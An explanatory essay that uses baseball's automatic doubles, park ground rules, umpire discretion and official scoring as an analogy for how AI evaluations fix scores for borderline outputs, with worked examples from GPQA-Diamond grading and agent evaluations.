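# Baseball's ground rules as a model for scoring AI evaluations

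## What is being compared?

In baseball, a ground rule specifies what happens when the ball meets a particular object or area of a ballpark, such as a scoreboard, a roof or a rolled-up tarpaulin. Often the batter gets two bases. An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and grading its output. Most outputs are plainly right or wrong, but the few that are neither still need a score. Evaluators could in principle treat these edge cases as baseball treats a ball stuck in a scoreboard, by writing down the outcome before the case comes up.

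### Runners, umpires and the dead ball

Two teams take turns batting and fielding. The fielding team's pitcher throws the ball towards a batter standing at home base. The batter tries to hit it into fair territory, the wedge of ground between two lines that run from home base to the fence, and becomes a runner if he succeeds. A player scores a run by touching first, second, third and home base in that order, according to UmpireBible's *Definitions of Terms*, a copy of the official rulebook's glossary. A runner can stop at a base, where he is safe, and continue when a teammate hits the ball. The fielders try to put the batter and runners out, for example by catching a hit ball before it lands or by touching a runner with the ball between bases. Three outs end the batting team's turn. A hit that gets the batter to second base is a double. A fair ball that flies over the outfield fence is a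 home run, and the batter and everyone already on base score.

All this running and throwing happens while the ball is live. Under the rule reproduced in UmpireBible's *Playing the Game*, the ball becomes live when the umpire calls "Play" and stays live until a legal cause makes it dead or an umpire calls "Time". While the ball is dead, the fielders cannot put anyone out. *Dead Ball*, from Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional competition in North America, explains that runners may still advance, but only because of something that happened while the ball was live. The rules therefore need to award bases. When a ball goes into the seats, the fielders have nothing to throw, and without a fixed award the batter could jog around all four bases.

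Four umpires make the rulings in a regular-season game, one near each base, according to MLB's *Umpire*. The one behind home plate decides whether each pitch was a ball or a strike. The others rule runners safe or out at their bases, and the umpires at first and third also decide whether a ball hit down the line was fair. Replay officials in New York review some of these calls and let the original ruling stand unless they find clear and convincing evidence for changing it.

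### The automatic double and the ground-rule double

Suppose there is a runner on first, and the batter hits a fair ball that bounces from the outfield over the fence into the seats. The ball is dead. The batter goes to second and the runner goes to third, even if the runner was fast enough to score easily or was already most of the way home when the ball left the field. Baseball-Reference's *Ground rule double*, an entry on a baseball statistics site, contrasts this fixed award with fan interference, where a spectator gets in the way of a live ball and the umpire places the runners where they would probably have ended up otherwise.

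Under the general rulebook, a ball that bounces over the fence is an automatic double in every park. A true ground-rule double comes from a rule written for a feature of a particular park. For example, under MLB's *Daikin Park Ground Rules*, a batted ball that goes through or lodges in the out-of-town scoreboard in left field at the Houston park is worth two bases, whether or not it bounces first.

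Most people call both of these ground-rule doubles. Baseball-Reference regards the wider usage as a mistake, and some commentators avoid it, but MLB uses the term that way at least for a ball stuck in the padding of any outfield wall. There is also a layer in between. According to MLB's *Ground Rules*, the Commissioner's Office issues universal ground rules for all major-league parks each season, and individual parks then add their own. One universal rule gives two bases for a batted ball that lodges in a roof above fair territory, unless the home park has a different rule. So a ground rule can apply everywhere, and the useful distinction is whether the rule behind an outcome applies at every park or only at a particular one.

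The two-base award for a ball that bounces over the fence is a convention, and its merit is that both teams know it beforehand. Nothing in the play itself makes two the right number. Through most of the 1920s such a ball counted as a home run, and the National League, which changed the rule after the American League did, kept it until the 1931 season.

### One evaluation from question to total

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that many evaluators use. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of AI developers, uses it to show how a score is produced.

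The task, or test item, is one question with four possible answers. The evaluator puts it into a prompt. In one widely used version, from OpenAI's simple-evals library, the prompt tells the model to think step by step and to end with a line giving a letter from A to D, such as "Answer: C". The output is some reasoning, usually with that line at the end. The grader, in this case a short program, searches the output for the expected pattern, extracts the letter and compares it with the answer key. The item score is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The evaluator repeats this for all 198 questions, and the total is the percentage correct. Because a model's outputs vary from run to run, evaluators usually run the whole set between 8 and 32 times and average the results.

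*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes human graders and judge models as well as programs. A judge model is a second language model that reads the output and scores it, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. An AI agent acts through software tools over many steps, and a grader can check the results of those actions instead of the agent's text. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the better check is whether a reservation exists in the test environment's database.

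Evaluators who run several trials of the same item must also decide how to combine the results. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three of three trials (0.75³) and about a 98% chance of succeeding in at least one (1 − 0.25³). Both ways of counting are common. If two of the trials are clear passes and the third is borderline, the ruling on the third affects the item's result only if the item requires three successes.

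AI researchers and the general public use totals to follow progress, and companies use them to choose products. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), connects evaluation reports with decisions about buying and deploying AI. It also acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their evaluations are reproducible and valid (validity is how far a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure).

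One question on GPQA-Diamond is worth about half a percentage point, which is well within the noise. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with various prompts and settings, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread of about twelve questions, and even that was not statistically significant. A single odd answer is therefore seldom worth disputing. Odd answers matter more when they have a common cause. If a model habitually writes "the correct option is B" instead of the line the prompt asked for, a strict pattern fails all of those answers, and the score drops for a reason unrelated to science. Averaging over more runs does not help, because the same thing happens in each.

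The right convention can also depend on what the evaluator wants to know. To compare the companies that host open models, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer, which lowered some hosts' scores considerably. For its public listing of models, it clears the errors before reporting a score, except in pathological cases. Both choices are reasonable, because Epoch AI wanted to detect unreliable hosts in the comparison, but their errors get in the way when it is ranking models.

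### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish between rules and standards. In *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, Korobkin (2000) describes a rule as attaching a determinate result to one or more triggering facts, as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour does. A standard requires somebody to judge a quality, such as whether a driver's speed was reasonable. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas an official gives a standard its content when applying it to what people have done.

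The scoreboard provision at Daikin Park is a rule. Baseball's best example of a standard is "ordinary effort", which the rulebook defines as the effort that a fielder of average skill at that position and in that league should show, allowing for the weather and the state of the field. Umpires need it for the infield fly, a high, easy ball on which they call the batter out before anyone has caught it if certain bases are occupied. The official comment that UmpireBible reproduces rejects sharper limits, such as whether the ball would come down on the infield grass, as arbitrary.

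Evaluations mix rules and standards. In a made-up example from Anthropic, an agent handles a refund for an annoyed customer. Three of the requirements for passing are rules: the agent must leave the support ticket marked as resolved, refund no more than 100 dollars and finish within ten turns. The agent also passes only if it "showed empathy for customer's frustration", which is a standard no matter who or what does the grading.

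A rule may stand in for a standard. *Let ’em Play*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the example of the foot fault in tennis, where a server may not step on the baseline. The real concern might be that servers should not go too far over the line, but players could argue about "too far" on every serve, so a hard line is easier to enforce. The answer line in GPQA-Diamond is a similar rule. Evaluators want to know whether the model can do the chemistry, and a letter after a colon is easy to check. The drawback is that a rule catches some cases that fall outside its purpose and misses others that fall within it, which Kaplow discusses as over- and underinclusiveness.

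### Four meanings of "automatic"

"Automatic" in baseball's automatic double means something different from "automated" in AI's automated evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an automated evaluation as one that scores individual items without direct human judgement. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The definition concerns who does the grading, so a judge model with a vague rubric meets it, and so does a program that compares letters. A human umpire rules on the automatic double, so it is automatic in some other way. The two terms involve at least four properties, and a ruling can have one without the others.

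An outcome can be fixed in advance, as it is by the Daikin Park rule, which is in print before the first pitch. The closest research practice is preregistration, in which researchers agree on their approach before they collect data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts it as best practice for evaluations. The network accepts that evaluators may have to refine a rubric for open-ended answers after seeing some early outputs, but it asks them to document each change and to adjust their methods on different items from those they report. This is a weaker advance commitment than baseball's, but it still constrains evaluators.

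A ruling can depend on something an official can observe. Under the universal ground rules, a ball resting on the rotating advertising signs behind home plate is in play, and a ball lodged in them is out of play. An umpire can walk over and see which has happened. Some conditions are harder to observe, but officials can redefine them to make them easier. The rulebook's strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through, runs from a point between the batter's shoulders and belt down to the hollow below the kneecap, so it depends on how the batter stands. For the ball-and-strike challenges introduced in 2026, MLB instead set the top of the zone at 53.5% of the batter's height and the bottom at 27%. In an AI evaluation, a grader can check whether a database holds a reservation, but judging empathy takes some interpretation.

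Discretion over the result is separate from discretion over the trigger. With fan interference, everyone may have seen the hand reach over the wall, but the umpire still has to choose how many bases to award. With an infield fly, the umpire must judge how easy the catch was, but has no choice about the result once the rule applies, because the batter is automatically out. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described an extreme case, a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* presents Hart as granting that judges have some discretion while denying that it turns the law into such a game. A judge model told to give a mark out of ten, with no criteria, comes fairly close to scorer's discretion.

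The last property is coverage of every case. Ground rules list the objects that somebody thought of. When something happens that they do not cover, the umpire-in-chief has residual authority to rule, as Referee, a magazine for sports officials, notes. A grading program usually has a default instead, which gives a score of 0 if the program finds no letter. In that sense the program covers every possible output without extra work, including those its author did not anticipate, though 0 may not be a sensible score for them.

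A strict letter-matching program seems to have all four properties, and a judge model with loose instructions may have none. Which of these properties do baseball's automatic rulings have? Which could an evaluation have while still measuring what it is supposed to measure?

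## How does an automatic ruling in baseball work?

An automatic ruling depends on the object involved, such as a fence, a screen or a camera, and on who sent the ball there and whether it bounced or touched a fielder on the way. Each combination has a fixed result, either an award of bases or an instruction to play on. Umpires can look up the result in the official rulebook, the universal ground rules, the rules of the park, or a manual of interpretations that MLB issues to its umpires.

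### Over, through or off the fence

Rule 5.05(a) of MLB's rulebook covers fair balls that leave the field or get stuck at its edge. Baseball Canada's *Official Baseball Rules* (2024) reprints MLB's text for that season, and the award rules have probably not changed since. Baseball Canada's summary of MLB's 2025 amendments covers infielders who stand in the wrong place and how to score the resulting plays. *Base coaches box, guidance for obstruction call among new rules* (2026), an article on MLB's website, lists that year's changes as ball-and-strike challenges, stricter limits on where coaches stand, and a ban on runners bumping into fielders to win a penalty.

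A fair ball that flies over the fence is a home run if the fence is at least 250 feet from home plate. If the fence is closer, the hit is worth two bases. Professional fields built since June 1958 must have fences at least 325 feet away along the foul lines, so this exception hardly matters in the major leagues. A fair ball that bounces over the fence is an automatic double. A ball that goes through or under the fence, or sticks in it, is also worth two bases, whether or not it bounced first.

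Other rulings apply when a ball comes off a fielder and leaves the field. A fly ball is a home run if it goes over the fence in fair territory and the fielder touched it at least 250 feet from home plate. If it leaves in foul territory, outside the two foul lines, the batter gets two bases. A bouncing ball is worth two bases whether it leaves in fair or foul territory.

### Two bases from where?

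Rule 5.06(b)(4) also awards bases on balls that nobody batted. Each runner gets one base if a pitch goes into the stands, and usually two if a fielder's throw does. If a fielder deliberately throws his glove at a fair ball and hits it, the batter and runners each get three bases. The ball stays live, so the batter can try for home at his own risk. There is no penalty if the glove misses the ball.

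To place runners, the umpire needs a starting point as well as the number of bases awarded. For a batted ball, the starting point is where each runner was at the time of the pitch. Baseball Rules Academy's article *How should a fielder or a runner react to a potential lodged ball?* (2024) gives an example from April 2023. With Freddie Freeman of the Los Angeles Dodgers on first base, James Outman hit a ball that disappeared into the bottom of the outfield wall. Freeman got third and Outman got second, regardless of how far they had run.

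For a wild throw, the umpire normally awards bases from where the runners were at the time of the pitch if the throw was the first play by an infielder. Otherwise, he counts from where they were when the ball left the thrower's hand. Baseball Rules Academy also describes a July 2024 play in which Houston's first baseman fielded a ground ball and threw to the shortstop at second base. The shortstop's throw back to first went wild and lodged in the padding on the railing of the dugout, the sunken bench area beside the field. Because this was the second play, the award depended on where the batter, Corey Seager, was when the shortstop released the ball. He had not yet reached first, so the two-base award put him on second. If he had already touched first, he would have been awarded third. Under the rulebook's official comment, that timing is a judgement call.

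Two fixed awards can also conflict. Suppose a runner on first waits between first and second to see whether a fielder will catch a fly ball, and the batter rounds first and stops just behind him. The ball drops, and an outfielder throws it into the stands. Both players touched first base last, so two bases each would put both of them on third. Under the rulebook's approved ruling for this play, the runner goes to third and the batter stops at second.

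A runner who is awarded a base still has to touch it and every base before it. If he misses one, the fielding team can appeal and the umpire may call him out.

### Screens and cameras

A ball that hits the netting that protects spectators may be live or dead, depending on where the net hangs and sometimes on who threw or hit the ball. The universal ground rules cover most of these cases, and the rulebook covers throws that get stuck in the netting. In the table, "backstop" means the barrier behind home plate.

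| What the ball does | Ruling | Where the rule is |
|---|---|---|
| Hits netting that faces a wall or railing and rebounds onto the field | Live | Universal ground rules (MLB) |
| Hits a screen behind an out-of-play area, such as a dugout | Dead, even if it rebounds onto the field | Universal ground rules (MLB) |
| Stays in the mesh of a screen protecting spectators, after a fielder's throw | Dead, two bases | Rule 5.06(b)(4)(G) (Baseball Canada) |
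| Lands on the slanting part of the screen above the backstop, after a fielder's throw | Dead, two bases | Rule 5.06(b)(4)(G) (Baseball Canada) |
| Hits a camera on the backstop, off the bat | Dead | Universal ground rules (MLB) |
| Hits a camera on the backstop, after a throw | Live | Universal ground rules (MLB) |

Most of these rulings follow from where the ball has been. Netting in front of a wall acts as a softer wall, so a rebound from it is treated like any other rebound. A ball that reaches the screen behind a dugout has left the playing area, so it stays out of play even if it bounces back. The universal rules treat the camera as part of the screen, and the two camera rulings differ because a batted ball that reaches the backstop is foul, and therefore dead if nobody catches it, while a throw that gets past the catcher normally stays live.

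The ruling can depend on which part of the netting the ball hits. Under MLB's *Progressive Field Ground Rules*, which cover Cleveland's park, a throw or pitch that comes back off the netting in front of a dugout is in play, but one that hits the netting attached to the dugout's flat roof is out of play.

The universal rules also make the objects easier to recognise. Parks should mark recessed, out-of-play railings in red, and every yellow line is in play. Players may not leave equipment on the top step of the dugout, because a ball on the bare step is live. The rules also cover violations of this ban, so a ball that hits a bat left there is dead.

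Where two outfield walls of different heights meet, the ruling depends on which wall a fly ball hits first. If it hits the higher wall above the level of the lower one and then bounces over the lower wall, it is a home run, because it had already cleared the lower wall's height. If it hits the face of the lower wall and bounces over the higher one, the batter and runners get two bases.

### Vines in Chicago and a foul pole in St. Louis

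Wrigley Field, where the Chicago Cubs play, has vines on its outfield wall. Under MLB's *Wrigley Field 2026 Ground Rules* (2026), a fair ball that goes into the vines and comes back out is live, and a batted ball that lodges in them is worth two bases. The general rulebook already lists vines among the things a ball can stick in, so the local rule mostly clarifies what happens when a ball comes back out.

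The Wrigley rules are a set of photographs with captions. Each of the ten numbered rules has its own page, with its number marked on the parts of the park it applies to. Another eighteen pages show the backstop, the dugouts, the camera wells (recesses for photographers), the safety nets and the walls. Photographs are a practical way to write rules about a building, because a phrase like "Front facing of screen attached to bleacher wall" is hard to picture for anyone who has not been there, and a number on a photograph shows which part is meant.

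The photographs are less useful when a ruling depends on what the ball did. Rules 6 and 7 both apply to the screens on the wall below the bleachers, the outfield seats. A ball that hits a screen and rebounds is live, while one that lodges in it is worth two bases, and a picture of an empty screen can't show which happened. Under another Wrigley rule, a ball resting on the ledge behind the rolled-up tarpaulin is live unless the umpire judges it unreachable and unplayable. San Francisco's park awards two bases for a batted ball on the wall that the umpire "deems unplayable", in MLB's words, so the award is fixed but depends on the umpire's opinion.

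Park rules also have to be updated when the park changes. MLB's *Wrigley Field Ground Rules* has the same two rules for the vines, but it also covers a seating area for relief pitchers on the edge of the field. The 2026 rules omit that area because the Cubs had moved those pitchers under the bleachers.

The ruling on a ball that hits a screen depends on the ballpark and on how the ball got there. Foul poles stand where the foul lines meet the outfield fence, and a fly ball that hits one is a home run. At Busch Stadium in St. Louis, a screen fills the space between the foul pole and the top of the outfield wall, and MLB's *Busch Stadium Ground Rule Particulars* treats it as part of the pole. A ball that hits this screen in flight is a home run, and so is one that hits the top of the wall in fair territory and then the screen. A ball that bounces off the playing surface into the screen is worth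 two bases. At Wrigley Field, a fair ball that hits a screen on the bleacher wall and rebounds remains live.

Teams can learn all this before they play. In Baseball Rules Academy's *Ball gets lodged in outfield wall. What happens now?* (2020), Rich Marazzi, a rules consultant to many major-league clubs, recommends that umpires and coaches walk round each park on their first visit of the year, look for places where a ball might get stuck, and discuss them at the home-plate meeting before each series.

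### The umpires' manual

The rulebook and the ground rules still leave gaps, and MLB fills many of them in its manual for umpires. The contents list of the 2019 edition shows 85 numbered interpretations, on subjects from jackets to balls that strike a bird (MLB, 2020). Most give the number of the rule they interpret.

A fly ball that lands on top of the outfield wall is one such gap, since it has neither cleared the wall nor hit its face. Under MLB's *Umpire Manual*, the ruling depends on where the ball goes next. If it bounces back onto the field, it is live, but a fielder can no longer catch it for an out. If it bounces over the wall, it is a home run, and if it stays on top, it is a ground-rule double. A park's own ground rules override any of these rulings where they differ.

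The manual also lists many rulings on deflected balls, which Baseball Rules Academy's *Balls Deflected Out of Play* reproduces. When a pitch comes off the catcher and goes straight out of play, the runners get one base. If it gets past him and is still on the field when a fielder accidentally kicks it out, they get two, even if it would have gone out anyway. If a fielder has full control of a batted or thrown ball and then drops it out of play, the runners get two bases from where they were when he dropped it. If the umpire judges that a fielder kicked or deflected the ball out on purpose, they get two bases from where they were at the moment of contact.

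Umpires can get a fixed award wrong. In a game between Miami and Tampa Bay that Baseball Rules Academy (2019) reviews, Tampa Bay's left fielder threw the ball in to the shortstop, who fumbled it to the third baseman, who accidentally kicked it into a camera well. The umpires sent two runners home, and Miami won 6–5. The review concludes that they misapplied the rule, because the left fielder had made the only throw and the award should have been two bases from where the runners were when he threw. The rule was in print, but the umpires still had to recognise which entry fitted a messy play and remember where the runners had been several seconds earlier.

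### Kevin Kiermaier's double

In October 2021 the Tampa Bay Rays and the Boston Red Sox were tied 4–4 in the thirteenth inning of a playoff game in Boston. With two outs and Yandy Díaz on first base, Tampa Bay's Kevin Kiermaier hit a long ball to right field. It bounced off the wall, hit the right fielder, Hunter Renfroe, and went over the fence. Díaz would very probably have scored if the ball had stayed on the field.

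The ruling depended first on whether the ball was still in flight when it touched Renfroe. Under the rulebook's definition, a ball stops being in flight when it touches the ground or any object other than a fielder. This ball had already hit the wall, so it was no longer in flight and the award was two bases. If it had hit Renfroe first and then gone over the fence without touching anything else, it would have been a home run, and Tampa Bay would have led 6–4.

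The ruling also depended on whether Renfroe deflected the ball deliberately. Umpires award two bases from the pitch when a fielder accidentally deflects a ball that is no longer in flight, but they count from the deflection if it was deliberate. Díaz was on first at the pitch, so an accidental deflection gave him third. A deliberate one would have let him score if he had already passed second when the ball hit Renfroe. Replay officials checked for intent, and the ruling remained two bases from the pitch, with Díaz on third and Kiermaier on second.

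From that point the umpires could not choose where the runners went. Even if they thought Díaz would have scored, they could not send him home, as they could have if a spectator had interfered with the ball. The next batter struck out, and Boston won 6–4 on a home run in its half of the inning.

Kevin Cash, Tampa Bay's manager, accepted the ruling, while many fans wanted the rule rewritten. These reactions are compatible because the umpires had applied the rule correctly and the fans mostly objected to the rule itself. A rule that let Díaz score would have been fairer on this play, but then whenever a ball came off a fielder and left the field, someone would have to estimate how far each runner would have got. The existing rule avoids that estimate but occasionally produces a result that almost nobody thinks is fair.

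### Addison Barger's double

Four years later, the dispute was over the trigger. In Game 6 of the 2025 World Series, MLB's championship, the Toronto Blue Jays were losing 3–1 to the Dodgers in the last inning, with nobody out and Myles Straw on first base. Addison Barger hit a ball to the outfield wall in left-centre, where it lodged under the padding. Justin Dean, the Dodgers' centre fielder, raised his arms instead of picking it up.

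The umpires ruled the ball lodged, and the replay officials upheld the ruling. Straw had to stop at third and Barger at second. Neither scored, and the Dodgers won the game 3–1 and the championship the next night. If the ball had stayed live, Straw would almost certainly have scored, leaving Toronto one run behind with Barger on base.

The award for a lodged ball was clearly two bases from the time of the pitch, so the argument was over what counted as "lodged". Baseball Rules Academy's *Lodged Ball* reproduces the manual's definition, under which the umpire must judge whether something interrupted the ball's natural path "long enough to affect further play". A ball that goes behind wall padding without leaving the field counts as lodged. That seems to fit Barger's ball, but the definition is hard to apply at the bottom of a wall. Baseball Rules Academy notes that pads are meant to hang high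 enough for a ball to roll underneath without sticking, so a ball that stays under the wall is not necessarily lodged. Pads also slip, though, and then balls do stick. From the stands, a ball wedged under a pad can look the same as one lying against it.

The ruling doesn't depend on how easily a fielder can retrieve the ball, so it doesn't matter that Dean could have reached down and picked it up. Baseball Rules Academy (2022) describes a more extreme case, in which a third strike got past Milwaukee's catcher and went under the padding near the backstop. (When a catcher misses a third strike, the batter can sometimes run to first.) The catcher retrieved the ball and threw to first in time, apparently with no trouble. The umpire ruled that the ball had lodged and gave the batter first base, and the replay official agreed.

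Dean's raised arms had no official effect. Outfielders learn to raise their arms when they think a ball is stuck, but only the umpire can stop play, by calling "Time". Baseball Rules Academy therefore advises a fielder to play the ball unless he is certain it is stuck, and advises runners to keep running. The fielder also has a motive to signal, because his team would much rather have a dead ball when a fast runner is on his way home. According to dumbdumb, a contributor to the umpires' forum Umpire-Empire, an umpire once had to go all the way to the wall in case the outfielder was bluffing. The same contributor points out that a fielder who plays the ball makes it look as if it was never stuck.

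Replay has made the fielder's reaction less important, but it is still evidence when no camera has a clear view. Baseball Rules Academy describes two plays from July 2019. In San Francisco, the right fielder raised his arms, then changed his mind and played the ball, and the batter, Javier Báez, reached third. The umpires sent him back to second, and replay confirmed the call. In Houston, home fielder Josh Reddick played a ball hit down the left-field line, and two Oakland runs appeared to score in the eleventh inning of a tied game. Houston challenged, and the replay official ruled that the ball had lodged, which sent one of the runners back to third. In both cases the officials could see what had happened, so the fielder's behaviour did not decide the call.

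What the fielder does also affects the evidence available to the umpire. Under the procedure Baseball Rules Academy describes, an umpire who can see that a ball is lodged stops play, whatever the fielder does. If he can't tell, the ball stays live and he goes to inspect it, unless the fielder gets to it first. Dean preserved the evidence for the call he wanted by leaving the ball where it was. If he had picked it up before an umpire could look, the play would have stood unless the replay officials overturned it.

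## Where does baseball keep human judgement?

Even an automatic ruling needs someone to decide what happened. In the 2025 World Series, a lodged ball was worth two bases, but an umpire still had to judge whether Addison Barger's hit had lodged. In other situations, umpires also choose the result, such as where runners go after a spectator interferes or what to do when the rules do not cover an event. The official scorer, who is not an umpire, judges how well the batters and fielders performed, which is the job in baseball closest to grading an AI system.

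### A hand over the fence

Under Rule 6.01(e), when a spectator interferes with a live ball, the ball is dead at once and the umpire imposes whatever penalty he thinks will undo the interference. If the spectator clearly prevented a catch, the batter is out.

MLB's *Spectator Interference* describes two plays from the 2024 World Series, both with Gleyber Torres of the New York Yankees batting. In Game 1, Torres hit what looked like a home run, but a fan reached well over the fence to catch it. The umpires gave Torres a double. They did not call him out, because the Dodgers' left fielder was not going to catch the ball. Later in the series, Mookie Betts of the Dodgers caught a ball Torres had hit to the wall, and the umpires called Torres out after a Yankees fan forced open Betts's glove and pulled the ball out.

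The umpire may also have to estimate what a runner would have done. In the rulebook's example, there is one out and a runner on third base when a spectator stops an outfielder from catching a fly ball. The umpire calls the batter out. If the ball was deep enough that the runner would have scored after the catch, the umpire lets him score, but on a shorter fly ball the umpire might keep him at third. On an automatic double, the umpire is not allowed to make this kind of estimate, even when the answer is obvious.

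A fixed award for spectator interference would be easy to abuse. If it were always two bases, a home fan who saw a visiting batter on his way to third could reach over the fence, touch the ball and hold him to a double. Nobody decides whether a ball bounces over the fence, so a fixed award for that doesn't create the same temptation.

A fielder who reaches into the seats for a ball does so at his own risk, and the fans there may go for it too. It counts as interference only if a fan reaches onto the field side of the fence, and the umpire then has to work out what would have happened without it.

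### When the rules run out

Rule 8.01(c) gives each umpire authority to rule on any point the rules do not specifically cover. In a pre-season game in 2001, a pitch by Randy Johnson of the Arizona Diamondbacks hit and killed a dove that flew across its path. The umpires ruled that the pitch did not count. By 2019, the umpires' manual had an entry for balls that strike a bird.

Teams can settle some gaps in the rules before the game. Under Rule 4.05, the home manager proposes any special ground rules he thinks necessary, such as rules for a crowd that has spilled onto the field. If the visiting manager accepts them, they apply. If he objects, the umpire-in-chief writes the rules himself, and they may not conflict with the official playing rules. The teams therefore have a rule before the first pitch even if the managers disagree, and the home team cannot impose one that suits it. In the major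 leagues, the printed ground rules for each park now leave managers less to settle.

Under Rule 8.02, umpires' judgement calls, such as whether a ball was fair or a runner was safe, are final, and players and managers may not object to them. A manager who thinks a decision conflicts with the rules may appeal, but only to the umpire who made it. When the Tampa Bay fielder kicked the ball into a camera well in 2019, whether he meant to kick it was a judgement call. The number of bases the runners should get for an accidental kick was a question about the rules, so his manager could ask for a correction.

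Video replay has since opened many judgement calls to review, so the text on finality now describes only part of what happens. It is still useful to distinguish judgement calls from questions about the rules. People can settle a disagreement about the rules by looking them up, but a disagreement about what happened may continue indefinitely unless someone has the authority to decide it.

### Hit or error?

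After an umpire rules a batter safe at first base, the official scorer judges how he got there. The scorer watches from the press box and keeps the game's statistical record under Rule 9. He credits the batter with a hit if the batter reached first by hitting the ball well, or charges a fielder with an error if the fielder botched a play he should have made. Either way, the runner stays on first and the number of outs doesn't change.

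The choice between a hit and an error does change the players' statistics. Batting average is hits divided by at-bats, and a batter who reaches first on an error normally gets an at-bat but no hit. A batter with 150 hits in 500 at-bats averages .300. If scorers had ruled ten of those hits errors, he would average .280, the difference between a very good season and an ordinary one. The pitcher's earned run average may change too, because it excludes runs that result from errors.

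The scorer judges errors by the standard of ordinary effort, which umpires also use for the infield fly. The standard ignores the individual fielder's ability, so a weak fielder can try his hardest and still get an error. Other rules limit the scorer's discretion. A fielder can commit an error without touching the ball, for example by letting an easy ground ball roll between his legs. Slow handling without a fumble or a bad throw is not an error, and neither are most mental mistakes. The scorer must still judge how an average shortstop would have handled the same bounce on the same field.

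In doubtful cases, the rulebook requires the scorer to give the batter the benefit of the doubt. If a fielder makes an exceptionally good play and still fails to get the batter out, it is safe to score a hit. The scorer must judge which cases are doubtful but cannot choose how to resolve them. This rule probably raises batting averages a little, but it does so for every batter, and without it each scorer would resolve doubtful cases by personal habit.

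To decide which runs to charge to the pitcher as earned runs, the scorer reconstructs the inning as if the fielders had made no errors and judges how far the runners would have got, giving the pitcher the benefit of the doubt. This is much like placing runners after spectator interference, except that the scorer may have to reconstruct several batters' turns instead of a single hit.

According to Baseball Rules Academy's *9.01 Official Scorer (General Rules)*, the scorer must make a preliminary call before the next batter's turn begins, and then has 24 hours after the game to confirm or revise it. A player or club that took part in the game can ask MLB's Chief Baseball Officer to review the final call. The request must normally arrive within 72 hours of the end of the game, or of the scorer's change if there was one. The Chief Baseball Officer can watch the available video but may overturn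 the call only if it was "clearly erroneous", so a debatable call stands. Nobody can change the decision after the review.

Rule 9 also contains an arithmetic check, known as proving the box score (the box score is the table of a game's statistics). Every batter who completes a turn must end up somewhere: he scores, he is out, or he is still on base when the inning ends. For each team, therefore, these two totals must match:

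*at-bats + walks + hit batters + sacrifice bunts + sacrifice flies + awards of first base for interference or obstruction = runs + runners left on base + the other team's putouts*

A batter gets first base free after four balls, which is a walk, or after being hit by a pitch. A sacrifice is an out that helps a runner advance, and a putout is the fielders' credit for an out. If a team has 34 at-bats, 3 walks, 1 hit batter and 1 sacrifice fly, the total is 39. If it also scored 5 runs, left 7 runners on base and made 27 outs, those add up to 39 too, and the box score balances. It would not balance if the scorer had forgotten a walk. The check tests whether the scorer has accounted for every batter, but not how well the scorer judged the plays. It cannot detect a hit that should have been scored as an error, because the batter has one at-bat in either case.

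Baseball relies on human judgement where it measures performance. The award for a ball that bounces over the fence only has to be known in advance and the same for both teams, but a batting average is supposed to reflect how well the batter hits. MLB could replace the scorer's judgement of "ordinary effort" with a simple rule, such as charging an error whenever a fielder touches the ball and fails to get an out. Scorers would seldom disagree, but the rule would penalise a shortstop who sprinted to reach the ball and barely touched it, and spare one who never came near it. An evaluator who sets a fixed score for borderline outputs faces the same problem, because the score is supposed to reflect what the model can do.

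Analysts now also measure batters without relying on the scorer's opinion. They calculate expected batting average mainly from the speed and angle of the ball off the bat, without asking whether a fielder should have caught it. But this measures the usual result of balls hit that way, rather than what the batter achieved.

### Challenging balls and strikes

The plate umpire's ball and strike calls used to be the best-known judgement calls that nobody could appeal. In 2026 MLB introduced the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) challenge system. The umpire still calls every pitch the batter doesn't swing at, but the batter, catcher or pitcher can challenge the call, which a tracking system then checks. The player must challenge within about two seconds, and his manager cannot do it for him. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one each time it is wrong.

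To make the strike zone measurable, MLB had to decide where over the plate to measure the ball, as well as how high the zone should be. Under the rulebook, a pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through any part of the zone over home plate, so the zone has depth as well as height and width. The challenge system, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS challenges*, measures the ball's position above the middle of the plate. A falling pitch can therefore pass through the front of the rulebook's zone but be too low when the system measures it.

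This happened in August to Joc Pederson of the Texas Rangers. Close Call Sports (2026), a site that logs and reviews ejections, found that the pitch was a strike at the front of the plate but had left the zone by the middle. The umpire refused Pederson's request for a challenge and ejected him in the dispute that followed. The call was defensible under the rulebook, but a challenge would have overturned it. The new system is more consistent than an umpire's eye, partly because MLB changed the definition of a strike.

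Players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season, an average of 4.35 per game, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). The system overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Skill varied a good deal, and J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia had the best rate among catchers with at least 75 challenges, winning 81%. The Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports that teams challenged more often in the playoffs and that batters did better than in the regular season.

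The 54% covers only challenged pitches, so it is not the umpires' overall error rate. Players challenge only a few of the pitches an umpire calls in a game, and they choose the ones they think he got wrong. They also challenge calls they are less sure about when the stakes are high. In figures up to mid-June from Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), the overturn rate was 46.5% in the most important situations and between 51% and 57% in the rest. The system corrected a little over two calls per game, and most other calls went unchallenged.

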